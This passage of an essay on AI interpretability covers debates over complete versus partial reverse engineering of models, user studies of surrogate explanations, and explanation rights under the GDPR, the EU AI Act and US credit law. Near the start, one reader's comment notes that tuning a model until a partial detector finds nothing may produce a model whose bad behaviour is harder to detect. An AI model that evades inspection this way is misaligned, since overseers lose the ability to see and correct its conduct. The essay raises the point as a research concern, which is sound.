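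Gao's evidence is the progress on circuits. A well-known circuit from 2022 for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Sparse models now perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model of 2018, and to learn from it how to build the next. He concedes that every existing method scores zero under the strictest tests researchers can devise.

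One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that an answer to even a single question cannot be perfect without proof that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The reader saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to find a well-supported answer. Another reader defended Gao on different grounds, arguing that if developers use a partial tool to detect bad behaviour and then adjust the model until the tool no longer detects any, they may end up with a model whose bad behaviour is harder to detect.

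Critics of the practical approach also worry that it will displace other research. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that ignore the internals and need fewer resources, so only projects that improve a score continue, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

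The evidence so far favours partial tools for specific problems in current models. No complete account exists for any model that people use, and the most complete accounts are of models built to be simple. But partial tools, like other forms of inspection, cannot rule out that a model has some dangerous property. This is the best reason to keep pursuing complete reverse engineering, which DeepMind's team still calls one bet among several.

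Results from the second half of 2026 have not settled the matter. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* treated the two positions as two of six research directions, which also include studying how circuits form during training and automating the analysis. It says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's publication feed, a July paper from the company found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger volume of automatic processing. An account of the small set might explain much of the model's deliberate reasoning, but a complete account would also have to cover the automatic processing.

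## What users, auditors and courts can do with each

Nobody can completely explain how a large model works, but people already have to act on the explanations available. A customer may want to predict which payments a shop's screening system will accept, and an auditor may want to find faults. A bank has to decide whether to use a model, and a rejected applicant may want to contest the bank's decision. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another, so the only way to know whether it helps with a task is to test it with people doing that task.

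Researchers rarely test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh and colleagues identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that only 128 (0.7%) included a study with human participants.

### Predicting the model's output

Bastani and colleagues extract a tree by generating new inputs at every node. To test whether people could read the result, they recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each student answered five questions about a random forest for diabetes risk using an extracted tree with 31 nodes, and five matching questions using a shorter rule list that imitated the same forest. The researchers asked the students to skip any question they could not work out in a minute or two.

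The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients who take arthritis medication. On that question, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. In a second test, on the controller that balances a pole on a cart, the students did at least as well with a tree as with an unordered set of rules, but the difference was not statistically significant.

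These questions asked what the tree or the list predicts, so they measured reading. How much a reader learns about the forest also depends on the surrogate's fidelity. Suppose that a model has two outputs, that a user reads the surrogate correctly with probability $r$, that the surrogate has fidelity $F$, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The user then predicts the black box correctly with probability

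$$rF + (1-r)(1-F).$$

The second term covers cases in which the user misreads a surrogate that was itself wrong, and the two errors cancel to give a correct prediction. At 90% fidelity, a user who reads the surrogate correctly 91% of the time predicts the model correctly 83% of the time, while one who reads it correctly 65% of the time predicts the model correctly 62% of the time. Raising the fidelity to 100% would increase the second user's accuracy only to 65%. When people find a surrogate hard to read, a clearer format can therefore improve their predictions more than a closer match to the model.

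Bastani and colleagues also compared the correct answers with the forest's behaviour on four of the five diabetes questions. The tree gave the same answer as the forest on all four, and the rule list did so on three. A difference of one question is too small to favour either.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports a larger set of experiments on how much it helps to see a model's workings. In total, 3,800 participants saw a model that estimates the price of New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. Everything else was the same, including the estimates. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates. That model was readable itself rather than a surrogate for another, but a short surrogate with high fidelity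 should help in much the same way.

Most inspection results are of little help in predicting a model's output. Someone who sees only the two flat partial dependence curves of the payment screen cannot predict its decision on any single payment. Curves work better when the features act separately, because a reader can then add up their effects. People who can run the model do not need to predict its output, so prediction matters mainly to outsiders such as the shop's customers.

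### Finding a fault

Being able to predict a model did not help people notice its mistakes. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the model's estimates were far off for some unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights were worse at detecting and correcting these errors than those who saw a black box. The researchers attribute this to information overload. People busy with the weights seem to have paid less attention to the apartment.

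The students in Bastani and colleagues' study did better at a different kind of checking. In one question, they were told that the controller's action should not depend on the cart's position and had to say whether the tree had this property. On each question about the controller, most students answered correctly, and the answers implied by the tree and by the rules were also true of the controller itself. But these students were told what to look for, while an auditor usually has to think of the property first.

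Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied that harder situation in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They watched 11 data scientists look for problems in a dataset and a model, and surveyed another 197. The researchers had planted common faults, such as missing ages filled in with the average. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, which is readable in itself.

Participants over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some noticed a suspicious pattern and then used the plot to explain it away. These were professionals using accurate plots, so the result is a problem for both inspection and readable models. Training may help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes an interview study of ten practitioners who used a tool that shows how strongly each piece of evidence favours one output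 over another. Most successfully answered questions with it, although they struggled with background concepts such as the probability of a class before any evidence. The study recommends a well-designed tutorial for every such tool, even for experienced users.

Knowledge of the subject matters at least as much as knowledge of the tool. Diabetes risk normally rises with age, but one extracted tree predicted a higher risk for younger patients than for older ones among people under 48 with high cholesterol. Bastani and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable, since high cholesterol is more unusual in a young person and so may be a stronger warning sign. They also suggest that doctors may press older patients harder to take precautions, in which case the forest's prediction reflects an effect of treatment. Neither the tree nor a curve for age within that group could show which explanation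 is right.

When a fault affects a subgroup nobody thought to examine, an auditor can find the pattern in a surrogate and then check it in the model itself, as with the diabetes forest.

### Deciding whether to deploy

An explanation can give a hospital a good reason not to use a model. Bastani and colleagues extracted a second tree, from a forest trained on another healthcare provider's patients, and noticed that the two providers recorded high cholesterol differently. The first provider had given 30% of its patients the code for an unspecified type and 2% the code for a mixed type, while the second had given 18% and 19%. A forest that relied on the unspecified code could therefore miss many patients at the second provider. Anyone could have counted the codes without the trees, but the trees showed which ones mattered to the forests.

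Justifying deployment with an explanation is much harder. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Trust is useful only if the system deserves it, and the studies of Kaur and Poursabzi-Sangdeh give little reason to assume that people can tell whether it does. Lakkaraju and Bastani had already shown that a high-fidelity surrogate can make an untrustworthy model look acceptable.

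Explanations also don't reliably improve the decisions people make with a model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. This average can hide cases where explanations help, as they did for the radiologists in the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite. A hospital would have to run its own trial to know whether explanations help its staff.

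In companies, several people usually share the decision. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) examines how data scientists and colleagues in other roles practise and negotiate interpretability. The manager who must approve a model may not understand a plot that satisfies its developer, which is another reason to test explanations on the people who will use them.

None of these studies compares a global surrogate with inspection on the same black box and task. Bastani and colleagues compared surrogates with one another. They argue that scores of each feature's influence would have missed the pattern in the diabetes forest, but they did not give the students such scores. A fair experiment would have three groups look for the same planted faults, one using the tree, one using a set of curves, and one using neither.

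### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

A person who contests a decision has a narrower aim than an auditor, which is to find out why it went against them and whether the reasons hold up. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the most common cases, they have the right to express a view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble.

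The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret.

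An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand her score. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

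The Vienna court's expert had proposed that the company give CK the personal data it used, the formula behind her score, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

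The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must explain concisely and clearly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard.

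The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand both which of their data were used and how, so a list of features alone would not be enough.

If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, or if the information includes other people's personal data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

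### Which explanations would satisfy the Court

The judgment does not mention surrogates or inspection, but its two main requirements can conflict. An explanation must be faithful to what the company actually did, and it must be short. An exact tree with 567 leaves would presumably fail the second requirement for the same reason as a formula. A short surrogate could fail the first. The surrogate that uses the billing currency agrees with the payment screen on every recorded payment, but customers given it as an explanation would wrongly believe that the shop had used their billing currency.

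A surrogate can also be wrong about the case in dispute. If it predicts that CK would get the contract, it repeats the error in the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her. The Court said explicitly that if the company's real profiling gave a different result from the one it communicated, it has to explain the difference. At a minimum, a company that relies on a surrogate would have to check that it gives the same result as the black box for the person asking.

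Telling people how different data would have changed the result avoids these problems, because the company gets the answer from the model itself. It changes one item, runs the model again and reports what happens. This is a form of inspection that gives reasons for a single decision. The payment screen shows its value and its limits. Suppose the screen blocks a customer with a foreign card and a home delivery address.

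| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Block |
| Home card | Pass |
| Foreign delivery address | Pass |
| Both | Block |

Either of the first two changes alone would get the payment through. A customer who was told only about these might make both to be safe and find the payment blocked again. Stating the whole rule takes one sentence and would prevent this mistake, so a surrogate is the better explanation when the model is this simple.

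With more features, many changes may each reverse a decision, and the company can choose which to report. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have secured a loan, the lender has an incentive to mention only the income. That explanation would be true, but the applicant would not learn that the postcode mattered, which is the ground for contesting the decision. The Court referred to variation in the personal data "taken into account", which seems to leave companies little room to choose, but it did not say how many variations they have to report.

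CK also wanted to verify the explanation. The judgment guarantees her access to her own data, so she can correct errors in them, but it does not adopt the expert's full list. The authority or court that receives the protected information will often have to check the logic. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work. If this included running the model, an authority could test an explanation on new inputs. This is a stronger check than the expert's list of past scores, which may include nobody whose data differ from CK's in just one respect.

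### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right still does not cover cases in which an official considers a model's output but genuinely makes up their own mind.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of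 the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system.

Annex III includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a system that screens a shop's payments would probably fall outside it. Article 86 also excludes the systems in point 2 of the annex, which concern critical infrastructure. Other laws can restrict the right under Article 86. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR comes first when both would apply.

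As the law is worded, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before that, the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) identifies the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems in Annex III, these now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment did not change it.

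The Article 86 right to an explanation may be hard to use before December 2027, because the amendment does not settle whether any system counts as high-risk before then. A lender could argue that none does, since the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The reasons for the delay also support the applicant. The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) cites late technical standards and national authorities that do not exist yet. A lender can explain a refusal without either.

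Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to organizations using high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this could mean that Article 86 does not apply to a credit model that a bank introduced in 2025 and never redesigns. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

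Neither a surrogate nor a curve can show the system's role in the procedure, which depends on who saw the score, what other evidence they had, and whether they could depart from the score. The main elements of the decision are the reasons for one outcome, including any that came from the official rather than the model.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before lenders used neural networks to assess loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

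The lender has to give the principal reasons, and the official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently. When a lender uses a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

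The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
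|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 35 | 40 |

Compared with all applicants, the applicant's largest shortfall is in income (20 points). Compared with those who just passed, the largest of the three shortfalls is in length of residence (15 points) and the smallest is in income. Both notices would be accurate, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what went wrong.

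The first method is the same calculation as a Shapley value. If a model is a sum of separate functions $g_j$, one for each feature, interventional SHAP gives

$$\phi_j(x) = g_j(x_j) - \text{average of } g_j,$$

which for a scorecard is the applicant's points minus the average points. The commentary thus describes a simple form of feature attribution that is older than SHAP. The second method uses the same formula with a different baseline.

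The factors in a scorecard don't interact, so each factor's points have a clear meaning. In a forest or a neural network, the same factor may count against one applicant and in favour of another, and no table of points exists. A lender can still calculate Shapley values, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these do not reliably show whether raising a feature would raise the output. An applicant could receive a valid list of factors, improve one of them, and end up with a lower score.

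In a 2022 circular, the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that explanations calculated after the fact are approximations that lenders must be able to validate, which may be impossible for some models. A regulator can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B. The Bureau was also right to ask for validation, which a lender can do by varying the factors it intends to name and checking that the model's score changes.

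### Choosing an explanation for each purpose

All three laws concern decisions about individuals, so none of them requires a global surrogate. The table shows how each kind of explanation can help with the four tasks and with complying with each law.

| Purpose | Global surrogate | Inspection | Reasons for a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs without access to the model | Best choice if it is short and has high fidelity | Works if the features act separately | Little help with other cases |
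| Finding a fault | Suggests where to look | Best test of a suspected fault | Slow, because it covers one case at a time |
| Deciding whether to deploy | Can reveal a reason not to | Can reveal a reason not to | Little help |
| Contesting a decision | Useful for comparison with other people | Useful for checking the stated reasons | Best choice |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Risky unless it is faithful to the procedure and right about this person | Rerunning the model with changed data may be enough | Required |
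| AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | Can help to identify the main elements | Required, with an account of the system's role |
| US credit refusals | Not required | Can identify the principal factors, if the lender validates them | Required |

The laws focus on individuals, which leaves a gap that auditors have to fill. Suppose a bank's model requires an income of 30,000 from applicants in one postcode and 40,000 from those in another. A refused applicant from the second postcode who earns 35,000 might learn that earning 5,000 more would have secured the loan. That explanation is true and might satisfy a court, but it does not reveal that applicants in the first postcode need 10,000 less. A surrogate tree that splits on postcode would show the difference, and an auditor could confirm it by changing the postcode and running the model again.
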